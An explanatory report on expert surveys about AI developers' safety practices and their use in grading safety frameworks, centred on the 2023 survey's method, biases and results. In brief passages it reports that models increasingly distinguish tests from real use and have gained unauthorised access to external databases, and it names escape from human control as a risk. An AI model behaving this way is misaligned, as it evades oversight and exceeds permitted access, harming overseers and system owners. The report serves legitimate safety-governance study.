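# Expert surveys on AI safety practice as a source of criteria for judging developers' safety frameworks

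## Why expert opinion is used to judge AI safety frameworks

A small number of companies, here called frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, many of them have published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to keep severe risks from their models at an acceptable level. These risks are catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or an AI system that escapes human control. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary.

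Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 developers signed commitments to publish their own frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, reports that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

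Four months before the first safety framework appeared, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts which practices AI developers should adopt to reduce risk. These ranged from testing a model before release to giving the board a risk committee. The researchers hoped that broad agreement could become a foundation for standards and regulation, and some people who now grade frameworks cite the survey's results in support of their criteria.

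### What a safety framework contains

Alaga and colleagues find four main components in the typical framework. In risk identification, the developer works out how its models could cause a catastrophe and which capabilities would make each scenario possible. Risk assessment covers how to test for those capabilities and interpret the results. Risk mitigation matches safeguards to levels of capability, and usually includes "red lines" at which the developer must stop until it can make the system safe. Risk governance covers who oversees the work, who checks that staff follow the framework, and what information outsiders get.

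The version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, it is rated "High" and OpenAI must have safeguards and security controls in place. If it could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, it is rated "Critical" and OpenAI must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. If-then commitments like these are a key part of most frameworks. In 2025 several developers acted on them, adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

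A few practices come up often in both frameworks and surveys. In a pre-deployment risk assessment, a developer identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks of a powerful model before releasing it. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do particular harmful things, such as manipulate people or help someone misuse it. In red teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and search a model for weaknesses. In a third-party model audit, an outside body examines a model before release and makes or contributes to a judgement of its safety.

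These definitions are loose enough that two experts can both favour "audits" and mean quite different things. *New Survey*, a June 2023 summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues that lists all their statements, gives each of these practices a single sentence. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) includes dangerous capability evaluations in the pre-deployment risk assessment, so an expert who endorses the assessment also endorses the evaluations. It also specifies that auditors get technical access to the model, such as the ability to retrain it for testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more broadly, as an examination of the whole company, including its information security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally, with deep access to non-public information.

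### Why outsiders grade frameworks

There is no universal standard for how much risk is acceptable, so each developer sets its own limit, and then often runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. Brundage and colleagues liken this to companies checking their own homework. They see a structural conflict of interest, because the firm that judges whether a model is too risky to release is also competing on capability, speed and market position. Alaga and colleagues worry about "safety washing", in which a company presents its framework as better than it is to a public that lacks the expertise to tell. They argue that published grades would expose shortcomings, and that companies that want to look responsible would compete to fix them.

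Regulators also need to be able to judge safety frameworks. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish one. It also sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Such fines can reward vagueness, because a developer that promises only to consider an action has made little commitment that it could violate. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers qualify even major decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

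Graders use a rubric, which is a set of criteria and a grading scale. A criterion is a quality on which the framework is graded, and an indicator is a narrower question that helps the grader decide. In the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, for example, grades run from A to F, and one criterion is "credibility", meaning how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. One indicator of credibility is whether clear causal pathways connect the parts of the framework to that result.

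Graders can easily confuse three questions: what developers do, what they should do, and how well a framework provides for it. For example, someone with access to a company could establish whether it commissions third-party model audits. Deciding whether developers should commission them requires a judgement about what reduces risk and what is worth the money and effort. Determining whether a framework provides for them requires reading the document to see whether it promises an audit, for which models, and before which decision.

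Expert surveys address only what AI developers should do. A respondent who strongly favours audits has given no information about whether OpenAI or Anthropic carries them out. A developer's documents may not settle that either, because a company might audit every model without writing the practice down, or promise audits and skip them. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limits of their own scores, which rest on documents alone. Every grader still needs some view of what developers should do, since a promise deserves credit only if the promised thing is worth doing.

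Criteria for judging safety frameworks can come from other industries as well as from expert opinion. Stelling and colleagues take most of theirs from aviation, nuclear power and finance, which have practised risk management for decades, and note that many of their criteria also include practices that experts backed in 2023.

### From company experiments to law

Schuett and colleagues place their survey within a simple model of how governance practices become law:

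1. Different companies experiment with different ways of governing themselves.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. Best practices inform the work of standards bodies.
4. Legislators turn the standards into law.

In spring 2023, AI developers were trying out safety practices but had not agreed on which ones the whole industry should adopt. OpenAI had commissioned the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, to test GPT-4 for risky behaviour before release. It had also just announced a bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws, and Schuett and colleagues could find no similar programme at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They surveyed experts mainly to help best practices emerge. They also expected the survey to be useful to standards bodies and legislators, because best practices, standards and laws often develop in parallel.

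In older high-risk industries, safety practices came largely from accidents, as investigators found out what had failed and companies changed their procedures. Stelling and colleagues explain why this may not work for frontier AI, where some of the possible harms are irreversible or global and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. A survey uses expert judgement to select practices instead. This is quicker and does not require anyone to be harmed first, but the older practices were trustworthy because they had been through a failure, and practices selected by a survey lack that test.

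Legislatures in the United States and Britain have not settled which AI safety practices are good. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, California's SB 53 leaves frontier developers to design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. All three laws are partly meant to generate the evidence that later laws will need. Britain has no legislation on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of evidence of safety before release.

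### Opinion where evidence is thin

In 2023, nobody could test whether a safety practice reduced severe risks from AI by comparing what happened with and without it. The catastrophes in question had not happened, and developers disclosed only some of what they did to prevent them. A year and a half later, Uuk and colleagues still described the effectiveness of mitigations as "underexplored". They found that many people had proposed measures without any systematic assessment of whether the measures work.

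Testing the models themselves only partly fills this gap, because tests can miss rare harms. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent trials on a model and sees no harmful output. If the model produced harm in 1 of every 100 trials on average, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the result is strong evidence against a harm rate that high. But if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the tester would still see no harmful output 99% of the time, so the result does very little to distinguish such a model from one that never produces harm.

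Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a general form of this limit. For a given testing budget, there is a harm rate below which no benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of feasible size can meet a stated standard of evidence for safety. That rate falls only as 1/n, where n is the number of trials, so certifying against a harm ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as many trials. The derivation assumes a fixed scoring rule and approximately independent trials. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites against this limit and judged current benchmarks adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones. Showing that a particular practice made a model safer is harder than showing that the model is safe, because it also requires some idea of what would have happened without the practice.

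There is more evidence now than in 2023, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management practices "remains limited". This is partly because a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to see how consistently developers apply these practices or how far they reduce risk. Bengio and colleagues also call the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply with their own frameworks, there are no standardised external audits of compliance, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little time or access. Testing before release has also become harder, since models more often distinguish a test from real use.

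The most encouraging evidence comes from outside testing. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety issues, which the developers then addressed. This is good reason to think outsiders catch faults that developers miss. It is unknown how much severe harm the testing prevented, if any.

Evidence about the dangers of AI has been arriving faster than evidence about the remedies. Singer and colleagues report that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, written for the United Nations, warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to be used. The main reason to ask experts is that developers have to decide whether to release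 their next model, and regulators have to decide whether a developer's framework is good enough, before anyone has the data to decide well.

There is a case for using expert opinion as a stopgap while evidence about which safety practices work is limited. Experts mostly rely on the same limited evidence as everyone else, though they can also draw on analogies with other industries and, if they work at the companies, some inside knowledge. A high level of agreement shows what well-informed people believe would help, but they could all be wrong.

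### The three main surveys

Schuett and colleagues ran the 2023 survey between 26 April and 8 May. They asked respondents how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. They used this term for companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks.

In their survey, published in November 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked experts whether a given measure would effectively reduce a given systemic risk, such as disruption of critical sectors or harm to democratic processes. An expert might think a practice should be required as basic good conduct but doubt that it would do much against a biological attack, so experts can answer the two surveys differently about the same practice.

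For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts to rate how severe various AI risks are, how vulnerable different groups and sectors are to each one, and how much responsibility developers, governments and others have for dealing with it. They used the Delphi method because data on many AI risks are scarce and the field changes quickly. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The rounds took place in late 2025, and the study was published in June 2026. The experts' answers are relevant to which risks a framework should cover, and much less to which practices it should contain.

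## How the 2023 survey chose its experts and wrote its statements

### Who the researchers asked

Schuett and colleagues had to decide for themselves who counted as an expert on safety practice at AI developers. They first chose sectors: AI developers, universities, civil society (nonprofits and think tanks), and a mixed group of government, consulting firms and other technology companies. They then chose organisations in each sector and people in each organisation, and finally added some people from outside those organisations.

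Schuett and colleagues used a purposive sample, meaning they picked respondents for their expertise instead of drawing them at random. They judged expertise by the number, quality and relevance of a person's publications and by the person's job. They also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part. They invited 92 people and 51 responded (55.4%), a high rate compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers.

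Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AI developers, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. Three preferred not to state their sector, and nobody reported working in government. Respondents could name more than one sector, and they gave 57 answers in total. The paper puts developers' staff at 43.9%, which is their share of the answers (25 of 57) and understates their share of the respondents, which was 49% (25 of 51).

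Schuett and colleagues published their summary with a list of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Eleven of them were at Google DeepMind and one was at Anthropic, but nobody listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an affiliation. About half of the developers' staff in the sample stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff's answers reflect the industry or mainly one company. The list also includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Noah Feldman, three people with ties to Open Philanthropy (a foundation that funds work on AI risk), and one researcher from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey.

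### Where the statements came from

Some of the 50 statements described practices that at least one developer already followed, such as pre-deployment risk assessments and dangerous capability evaluations. Others described plans, such as OpenAI's announced plan to commission third-party model audits. The researchers took further ideas from the academic literature, including incident reporting and outside audits of a company's governance, and from discussions with experts and colleagues.

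Respondents had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. About a quarter of respondents skipped optional statements, each of which received 36 to 39 answers. Several of the most divisive statements were optional, such as the one on letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before release, so there is less evidence on those practices.

The researchers invited respondents to name practices missing from the 50 statements. Respondents suggested another 50, including protection for whistleblowers, saved logs of people's interactions with a model, and public involvement in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

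### Scale, anonymity and pre-registration

For each statement, respondents could choose "strongly disagree" (scored −2), "somewhat disagree" (−1), "neither agree nor disagree" (0), "somewhat agree" (1), "strongly agree" (2) or "I don't know" (not scored). The paper reports total agreement, which is the share of all respondents to a statement who somewhat or strongly agreed, so "I don't know" answers lower it. It also reports mean agreement, which is the average score excluding "I don't know" answers.

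Total agreement and mean agreement can give quite different impressions. On the statement that developers should adopt enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk, 14 people strongly agreed, 15 somewhat agreed, 6 were neutral, 1 somewhat disagreed, 2 strongly disagreed and 13 did not know. Total agreement was therefore 29 out of 51, or 57%, which looks like a narrow majority. Mean agreement, which leaves out the people who did not know, was (14 × 2 + 15 × 1 − 1 × 1 − 2 × 2) / 38 = 1.00, or "somewhat agree". Of the 38 people who had a view, 76% agreed.

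The median respondent finished in 11 minutes and the average respondent rated about 45 statements, which leaves less than 15 seconds per statement. That is enough time to report an existing opinion, but hardly enough to think through what a practice would cost or how a company might evade it.

To protect respondents, the researchers collected names and consent in one online form and opinions in another. They also promised not to publish the demographic data or the written comments. These measures probably made it easier for developers' staff to be candid about what their employers should do. Without the demographic data, however, outsiders can use the published data to check the overall totals but not the comparisons between sectors.

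The researchers pre-registered the survey by publicly filing a plan for running it and analysing the answers. They mostly followed the plan, but they dropped some regressions because the sample was too small and used simpler tests of group differences instead. They searched, as planned, for clusters of respondents who answered alike, and found no clearly separate groups. They also added several headline statistics that were not in the plan, including the survey's best-known result, majority support for 49 of 50 practices. That this result was unplanned matters little, because a simple count gives researchers few opportunities to pick the answer they would like.

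### The workshop

On 5 May 2023, three days before the survey closed, the researchers held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited. Twenty-one attended, and the hosts reminded them to fill in the survey. Some people may therefore have answered after discussing best practices with the researchers and one another, though nobody has shown that this changed any answers.

The researchers asked what was holding back best practices for AGI developers. One participant pointed out that it can be hard to work out what the best practice is, and also hard to get companies to adopt it. Participants suggested several obstacles to working it out:

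- There were no suitable criteria for evaluating things like model audits and dangerous capability evaluations.
- People had not agreed on definitions of terms such as "AGI" and "general-purpose AI".
- The field was changing quickly, while refining a practice takes time.
- Experts disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive, and were unsure about matters such as AI's effect on the economy and national security.
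- Many existing initiatives did not address the particular problems of AGI developers.

Most of the obstacles to adoption involved competition or law. A developer might give up some profit for safety only if its rivals did the same, or might race ahead because it believed a less responsible company would otherwise take the lead. Companies that cooperate on safety could violate antitrust law, and a company that discloses a risk may give evidence to someone who later sues it.

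Participants also listed research questions, such as how to design tests that could disprove a claim that an AI system is aligned, and how to let outsiders examine a model without revealing sensitive information. Several of their proposed remedies involved outside pressure, including binding regulation and independent audits of whether companies follow best practices.

The first obstacle on the list is a problem for anyone who wants to use the survey as a standard. All but one of the survey's respondents favoured third-party model audits, yet people from the same pool of invited experts said that there were no suitable criteria for evaluating them. People can be sure that someone should inspect a model and still be unsure what a good inspection involves, but someone who grades a safety framework needs to know what it involves.

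### Who was missing from the sample

Schuett and colleagues write that deciding who was a leading expert was subjective, that they probably favoured people they knew, and that they likely missed some experts they should have invited. The people who responded may also have differed from those who did not. The researchers think the small sample is less of a problem than it seems, because the field was small and the 92 people they invited included many of its leading experts.

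The most popular practices would still have had majority support if all 41 people who did not reply had opposed them. Fifty respondents favoured third-party model audits, which is 54% of the 92 people invited. Sixteen of the 50 statements each had at least 47 supporters, which is more than half of those invited.

This arithmetic does not account for people the researchers never invited, and neither do the paper's 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals estimate how much an average would vary between random samples. This sample was not random, and the larger uncertainty is about how other experts would have answered.

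Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include specialists in safety engineering, people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scholars who study organisations. AI researchers are well placed to judge whether a dangerous capability evaluation is feasible, so the absence of these other experts matters less there. It matters more for the several statements about how to run a company safely, such as whether it needs a chief risk officer, whether its internal auditors should report to the board, and whether two people should have to approve a critical decision. People in older industries have long experience of such arrangements, but few AI researchers do. Consistent with this, a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a standard idea elsewhere.

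In 2025 The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research, mainly in economics and the social sciences, had two evaluators assess the survey. According to Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, both rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy, though the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. But both had serious reservations. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists among the survey's main limitations that the sample may have contained too many safety-minded people.

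The sample probably did lean toward people who take severe AI risks seriously, since Schuett and colleagues looked for people with a record of work on AGI safety and governance, and people who think the danger is exaggerated are less likely to have one. The researchers see this focus as partly a strength, given what they wanted to find out. That is reasonable for some purposes, because people who take severe risks seriously are likely to have thought hardest about how to manage them. Their judgment is less convincing on whether a practice's benefits justify the money and effort it requires, because an expert who considers catastrophe very unlikely would value preventing it much less.

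The second evaluator, quoted in Reinstein and Pacchiardi's *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), raised a different problem. The researchers based some of their statements on what developers already did or planned to do, then surveyed a sample in which about half the people worked for developers. It would be surprising if those people disapproved of these practices. One suggestion in the evaluations was that the researchers should have set an explicit rule for which practices to include.

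Schuett and colleagues had a reason to start from developers' own practices, since in their model best practices emerge from companies' experiments. But they reported that developers' staff agreed with the statements more, on average, than academics or members of civil society did. They suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. The result also fits the evaluator's explanation that people endorse what their employers do.

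Some answers to individual statements count against the evaluator's explanation. Developers' staff also supported board risk committees more than other respondents did, although the researchers found no public evidence that any developer had one. They were less supportive of pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities and of notifying governments before release. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and with groups this small only a large difference would have been. A better test would be to label each statement by its origin and check whether developers' staff especially favoured those that came from developers.

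An evaluator also objected that it is hard to see how a survey of opinion supports the paper's conclusion that developers need to improve their risk management. The objection is right about the survey, but the conclusion also depends on the researchers' search of public information, which found no chief risk officers, internal audit teams or board risk committees at the developers. That is some evidence of a gap, though a company could have any of these without publicizing it.

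### What respondents agreed to

Before showing the statements, the researchers defined "AGI", "AGI labs" and "AGI safety and governance practices". Respondents had to interpret most of the other words for themselves.

Under the statement with the highest mean agreement, developers should take "extensive measures" to find and assess the dangers of "powerful models" before releasing them. Readers could take "extensive" to mean two weeks of tests by the team that built the model, or six months of work with outside specialists in biology and cybersecurity. "Powerful", which appears in 15 of the 50 statements, could cover GPT-4, released in March 2023, or only far more capable future models.

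Another statement read, "AGI labs should establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment." The researchers gave examples, such as limits on who can use a model and on its internet access, but did not specify how strict the limits should be. Almost no one could oppose "appropriate" restrictions, because anyone who finds a restriction excessive will also think it inappropriate. Someone who wants a short list of banned uses and someone who wants to keep the model from the public can both strongly agree. A statement that developers should take "adequate measures" against espionage has the same problem.

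The statement that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" seems more concrete, but it doesn't specify how long the auditors get, how much access they have, who pays them, or what happens if they find something alarming. A company could commission an audit, receive a damning report, release the model the next day, and still have followed the recommendation.

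Suppose a third of experts want a one-week audit, a third want a one-month audit, and a third want a six-month audit with full access to the model. All of them would agree with the statement. If the stricter experts think a shorter audit is better than nothing, there is a consensus, but only for the one-week audit. If they think a short audit is worse than none because it gives false reassurance, there may be no version that a majority supports. We cannot tell from the 2023 survey which of these is the case.

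Technical terms can be as ambiguous as adjectives. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some people use "red teaming" to mean investigating particular lines of attack connected to a specific risk, while others use it differently. The speaker warns that a red-teaming requirement will not achieve its purpose if the people drafting it have not worked out what that purpose is.

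The statements also gave no dates for adoption. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have thought developers should adopt a practice immediately, and others that they should do so in three to five years or as AGI approaches. A grader would find a framework without the practice already deficient if developers should adopt it immediately, but might accept its absence for years if they can wait until AGI approaches.

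The statements also did not mention the money, time or staff that the practices would require. The first Unjournal evaluator thought that respondents were mostly agreeing in principle, without having to face the trade-offs of real governance, and asked whether they would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. The researchers did not ask respondents this, or ask them to rank the practices or divide a budget between them. A respondent could therefore support all 50 without giving anything up, which a developer with limited staff and a release date cannot do.

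Schuett and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They suspect the abstract wording raised agreement, and they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They wanted to learn which general ideas had broad support so that others could work out the details. They say the results show what respondents thought of each idea overall, and that why, how and when to carry it out remain open to debate.

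This is a good reason to run the survey as a first step, because when a field has hundreds of proposals, it helps to know which ones few experts object to. It gives less support for using the results as a standard, because the details the researchers postponed are what distinguish a serious practice from a token one.

Some of the survey's results suggest that adding detail to a statement reduces agreement. Two statements named specific standards as examples, one for enterprise risk management and one for information security, and many respondents answered "I don't know" to each. The researchers think the examples may have been too specific. Respondents were also more enthusiastic about "appropriate safety restrictions" in general than about particular ways of releasing a model, such as in stages.

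The researchers suggest that last result arose because the statements about release strategies were too general, since the right strategy depends on the context. So they suspect that general wording raised agreement across the survey but lowered it here. Both could be true, because a vague statement may reassure some readers and worry others. The researchers could have tested this by giving half the respondents a more detailed version of each statement. Asking respondents for their reasons would also have helped, since they could only choose a point on the scale.

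### Acquiescence bias

The format of the questions may also have increased agreement. Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of what it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. More than a hundred studies have found this bias, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005).

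Saris and colleagues describe three explanations for why people tend to agree with survey statements, each of which has some support. Some people are agreeable by temperament and dislike conflict. Others assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer because the researcher seems to know more. Others stop thinking early, and because people tend to look for reasons a claim is true before reasons it is false, they are likely to stop at "agree".

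The polling company YouGov measured the effect in Britain by randomly giving people different versions of a question about the war in Ukraine. When asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukrainians, 24% agreed. When asked whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17% chose "too little". YouGov attributes the gap to acquiescence, although some of it may be due to the second version offering "about the right amount" as an answer.

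People may be especially prone to agree when a statement describes something admirable. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes a comparison between an agree/disagree scale and one on which people rated how well a statement described them. Among positive statements, such as "I consider myself a leader", half had a measurably lower average score on the second scale. The 2023 statements have a similar appeal, since few people who work on AI safety would want to disagree that a company should assess its risks.

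Not every experiment finds acquiescence bias. Wessman (2023), in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, analysed answers from 4,444 people who rated political proposals in one of three formats. Acquiescence would raise agreement in the agree/disagree format, but average agreement there was 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when each question had its own tailored answers. Fewer than 1% of people fully agreed with both a proposal and its reverse. However, the formats also differed in layout and in the range of views people could express, so Wessman cautions that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the answer options.

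It is hard to say how much acquiescence affected the 2023 survey. Earlier research that Wessman reviews links the bias to less formal education, which suggests that experts are less susceptible than the public. The experts also probably had, for the most part, little reason to defer to the researchers. But they answered quickly, and some statements were about corporate governance, which many of them may not have thought much about.

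If acquiescence had as large an effect as in YouGov's experiment, more than 90% of respondents would still support the most popular practices. Support for three of the least popular, including enterprise risk management, would drop from about 57% to about 50%. Acquiescence therefore cannot plausibly explain the consensus on audits or risk assessments, but it could explain why nearly every practice on the list had majority support.

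Agreeing with any of the 50 statements meant supporting a safety practice, so the researchers could have checked for the bias by reversing some of them. For example, half of the respondents could have instead read that a developer may release a powerful model without an outside audit when its own tests find nothing alarming. The share who disagreed would have given a second estimate of support for audits. Reversed statements have their own problems, though, since Saris and colleagues found that people answer agree/disagree questions less reliably when the statement contains the word "not".

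They also point out that "disagree" is ambiguous. A person may disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because they are usually unhappy, or because they are always happy and "generally" is too weak. The same could happen with some of the 2023 statements, such as the one that developers should "only gradually increase" the computing power they use for their largest training runs. An expert who thought developers should stop increasing it altogether might well have disagreed, and the researchers would have counted that answer with those of people who wanted no limit.

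## What the 2023 survey found

The experts who answered the 2023 survey agreed with nearly every statement in it. On average, 85.2% of respondents to a statement agreed that developers should adopt the practice. Mean agreement across the list was 1.39, a little closer to "somewhat agree" (1) than to "strongly agree" (2). Of the 2,285 answers Schuett and colleagues collected, 103 (4.5%) expressed disagreement and 98 were "I don't know". On 28 of the 50 practices, more than half of respondents chose "strongly agree".

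Few respondents opposed even the lowest-ranked practices. The highest share of opposition, 6 of 37 people (16.2%), was to the practice of not releasing models much more capable than any existing one. Practices ranked low mostly because respondents agreed with them only mildly, were neutral, or did not know.

### The most popular practices

Seven practices had total agreement of 98%, the highest in the survey:

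- pre-deployment risk assessments
- dangerous capability evaluations
- third-party model audits
- safety restrictions on powerful models after release
- red teaming by outsiders before release
- monitoring of released systems, including how people use them and how they affect society
- internal review of research for possible harms before publication

For each of these practices, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed. The remaining answer was neutral for risk assessments and safety restrictions, "I don't know" for dangerous capability evaluations, "somewhat disagree" for audits and monitoring, and "strongly disagree" for red teaming and internal review.

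The survey had 51 respondents, so each one accounts for almost two percentage points. Four more practices had 49 supporters (96%), one short of the top group: using state-of-the-art safety techniques, reporting safety incidents, having an emergency response plan, and having a significant fraction of staff work on safety rather than capabilities.

The 98% also covers only the people who replied. Audits would still have narrow majority support if all 41 experts who did not reply had opposed them, but most of the practices on the list would not. Forty people supported registering large training runs with a government, or 43% of the 92 people invited. None of the 20 optional statements could have kept a majority, because no more than 39 people answered any of them.

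The five practices with the highest mean agreement were pre-deployment risk assessments (1.90), dangerous capability evaluations (1.88), third-party model audits (1.80), safety restrictions (1.80) and red teaming (1.76). All five were among the seven with 98% support.

Further down the list, total agreement and mean agreement can rank practices differently. For example, 47 of 51 respondents (92%) agreed that developers should release powerful models in stages, while 40 of 51 (78%) agreed that they should comply with information security standards. Security standards still had the higher mean (1.48 against 1.33), because more people strongly agreed with them (31 against 25) and the mean leaves out the seven people who did not know. Anyone who uses the survey to choose criteria therefore has to decide whether the number of people who agree or the strength of their agreement matters more.

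### Results by area

Schuett and colleagues group the practices into areas for ease of discussion, but respondents never saw the groupings. The table below uses the same areas, except that it also counts publishing the results of risk assessments and of outside scrutiny as communication. It omits background checks on directors and key staff (1.33), which belong to no area.

| Area | Practices | Average of the means | Highest mean | Lowest mean |
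|---|---|---|---|---|
| After release | 4 | 1.7 | Monitoring systems and their uses (1.75) | Emergency response plan (1.65) |
| Information security | 6 | 1.5 | Plan for security incidents (1.74) | Security on a par with intelligence agencies (1.40) |
| Development | 8 | 1.5 | Dangerous capability evaluations (1.88) | Registering large training runs (1.06) |
| Risk management | 6 | 1.4 | Pre-deployment risk assessment (1.90) | Enterprise risk management (1.00) |
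| External scrutiny | 7 | 1.4 | Third-party model audits (1.80) | Scrutiny by rival developers (0.72) |
| Communication | 10 | 1.2 | Internal review before publication (1.69) | Notifying other developers (0.44) |
| Deployment | 8 | 1.2 | Safety restrictions (1.80) | Avoiding jumps in capability (0.64) |

Most areas contain both very popular and fairly unpopular practices, so it would be misleading to say that experts favour external scrutiny, for instance, without saying which kind.

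On model development, respondents strongly supported dangerous capability evaluations and pausing development if a model proves dangerous enough (1.61, with 47 of 51 in favour). The basic if-then commitment in a safety framework is to test for dangerous capabilities and pause if they are found, so the experts had endorsed the general form of these frameworks a few months before any developer published one. Schuett and colleagues add that it was still unclear exactly what a developer should do after finding a dangerous capability, and whether several developers could pause together.

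Respondents supported risk assessments more strongly than dedicated oversight roles and bodies. Risk assessments before release and before training scored 1.90 and 1.65, while a board risk committee scored 1.39, a chief risk officer 1.38, and an internal audit team 1.29. A clear majority still supported each of these three, but the survey provides weaker support for grading a framework on its governance than on its risk assessments.

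On deployment, respondents supported the general aim more strongly than particular ways of achieving it. Safety restrictions scored 1.80, compared with 1.33 for releasing models in stages, 1.25 for open-sourcing powerful models only after showing that it is safe, and 1.19 for offering them only through an API, which lets customers use a model without getting a copy of it. The API statement had the softest wording in the survey, that developers should "strongly consider" the practice, and the researchers suspect that a firmer version would have scored lower.

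Experts agreed strongly with all four practices for the period after release, which scored between 1.65 and 1.75. At the time, Schuett and colleagues could confirm only one of these from public information, which was that OpenAI and Google DeepMind monitored their systems. They found no public statements on how far developers kept testing released models for dangerous capabilities or reported safety incidents, or on whether developers had emergency response plans.

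### The least popular practices

The table below shows how many people gave each kind of answer about the seven practices with the lowest means.

| Practice | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other developers before release | 16 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Avoid jumps in capability | 21 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Let rival developers' researchers examine models | 23 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0.72 |
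| Notify parties the model will harm | 20 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Notify a government before release | 37 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Treat internal use of a model like a release | 28 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Enterprise risk management | 29 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 1.00 |

Notifying other developers was the only practice without majority support. Sixteen of 38 people (42%) agreed with it, or half of the 32 who had a view. Only five opposed it, and 11 were neutral, the largest neutral share (29%) for any practice.

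Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought such notice was unrealistic. They suspect that developers were already giving it, because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day. The shared release date is weak evidence, since rivals can learn of each other's plans in other ways.

A low score can have different causes. With enterprise risk management, the main problem was unfamiliarity, as 13 of 51 respondents (25.5%) answered "I don't know", the highest rate in the survey. Eight of the 13 worked at developers, about a third of the developers' staff in the sample, so the people whose companies would have to adopt the practice knew no more about it than the other respondents. The researchers say they should have described it more accessibly.

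Open-sourcing divided respondents more. Twenty-nine of 51 strongly agreed that developers should not open-source powerful models without showing that it is safe, but seven disagreed, and no practice had more opponents. The statement that developers should avoid creating hype about AGI when they release models had a similar mean (1.18 against 1.25), but only one respondent disagreed and most only somewhat agreed. A grader who adopts a criterion on open-sourcing therefore takes a side in a dispute among experts. Few experts would object to a criterion on hype, but few would feel strongly that a framework needed it.

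Five of the ten lowest-ranked practices require a developer to inform or admit an outside party before it trains or releases a model: the three kinds of notice in the table, scrutiny by rivals, and registering large training runs with a government. Audits and red teaming, which were among the most popular practices, also involve outsiders, but the developer chooses and hires them. Respondents may have been reluctant to give governments and competitors a say in a developer's plans.

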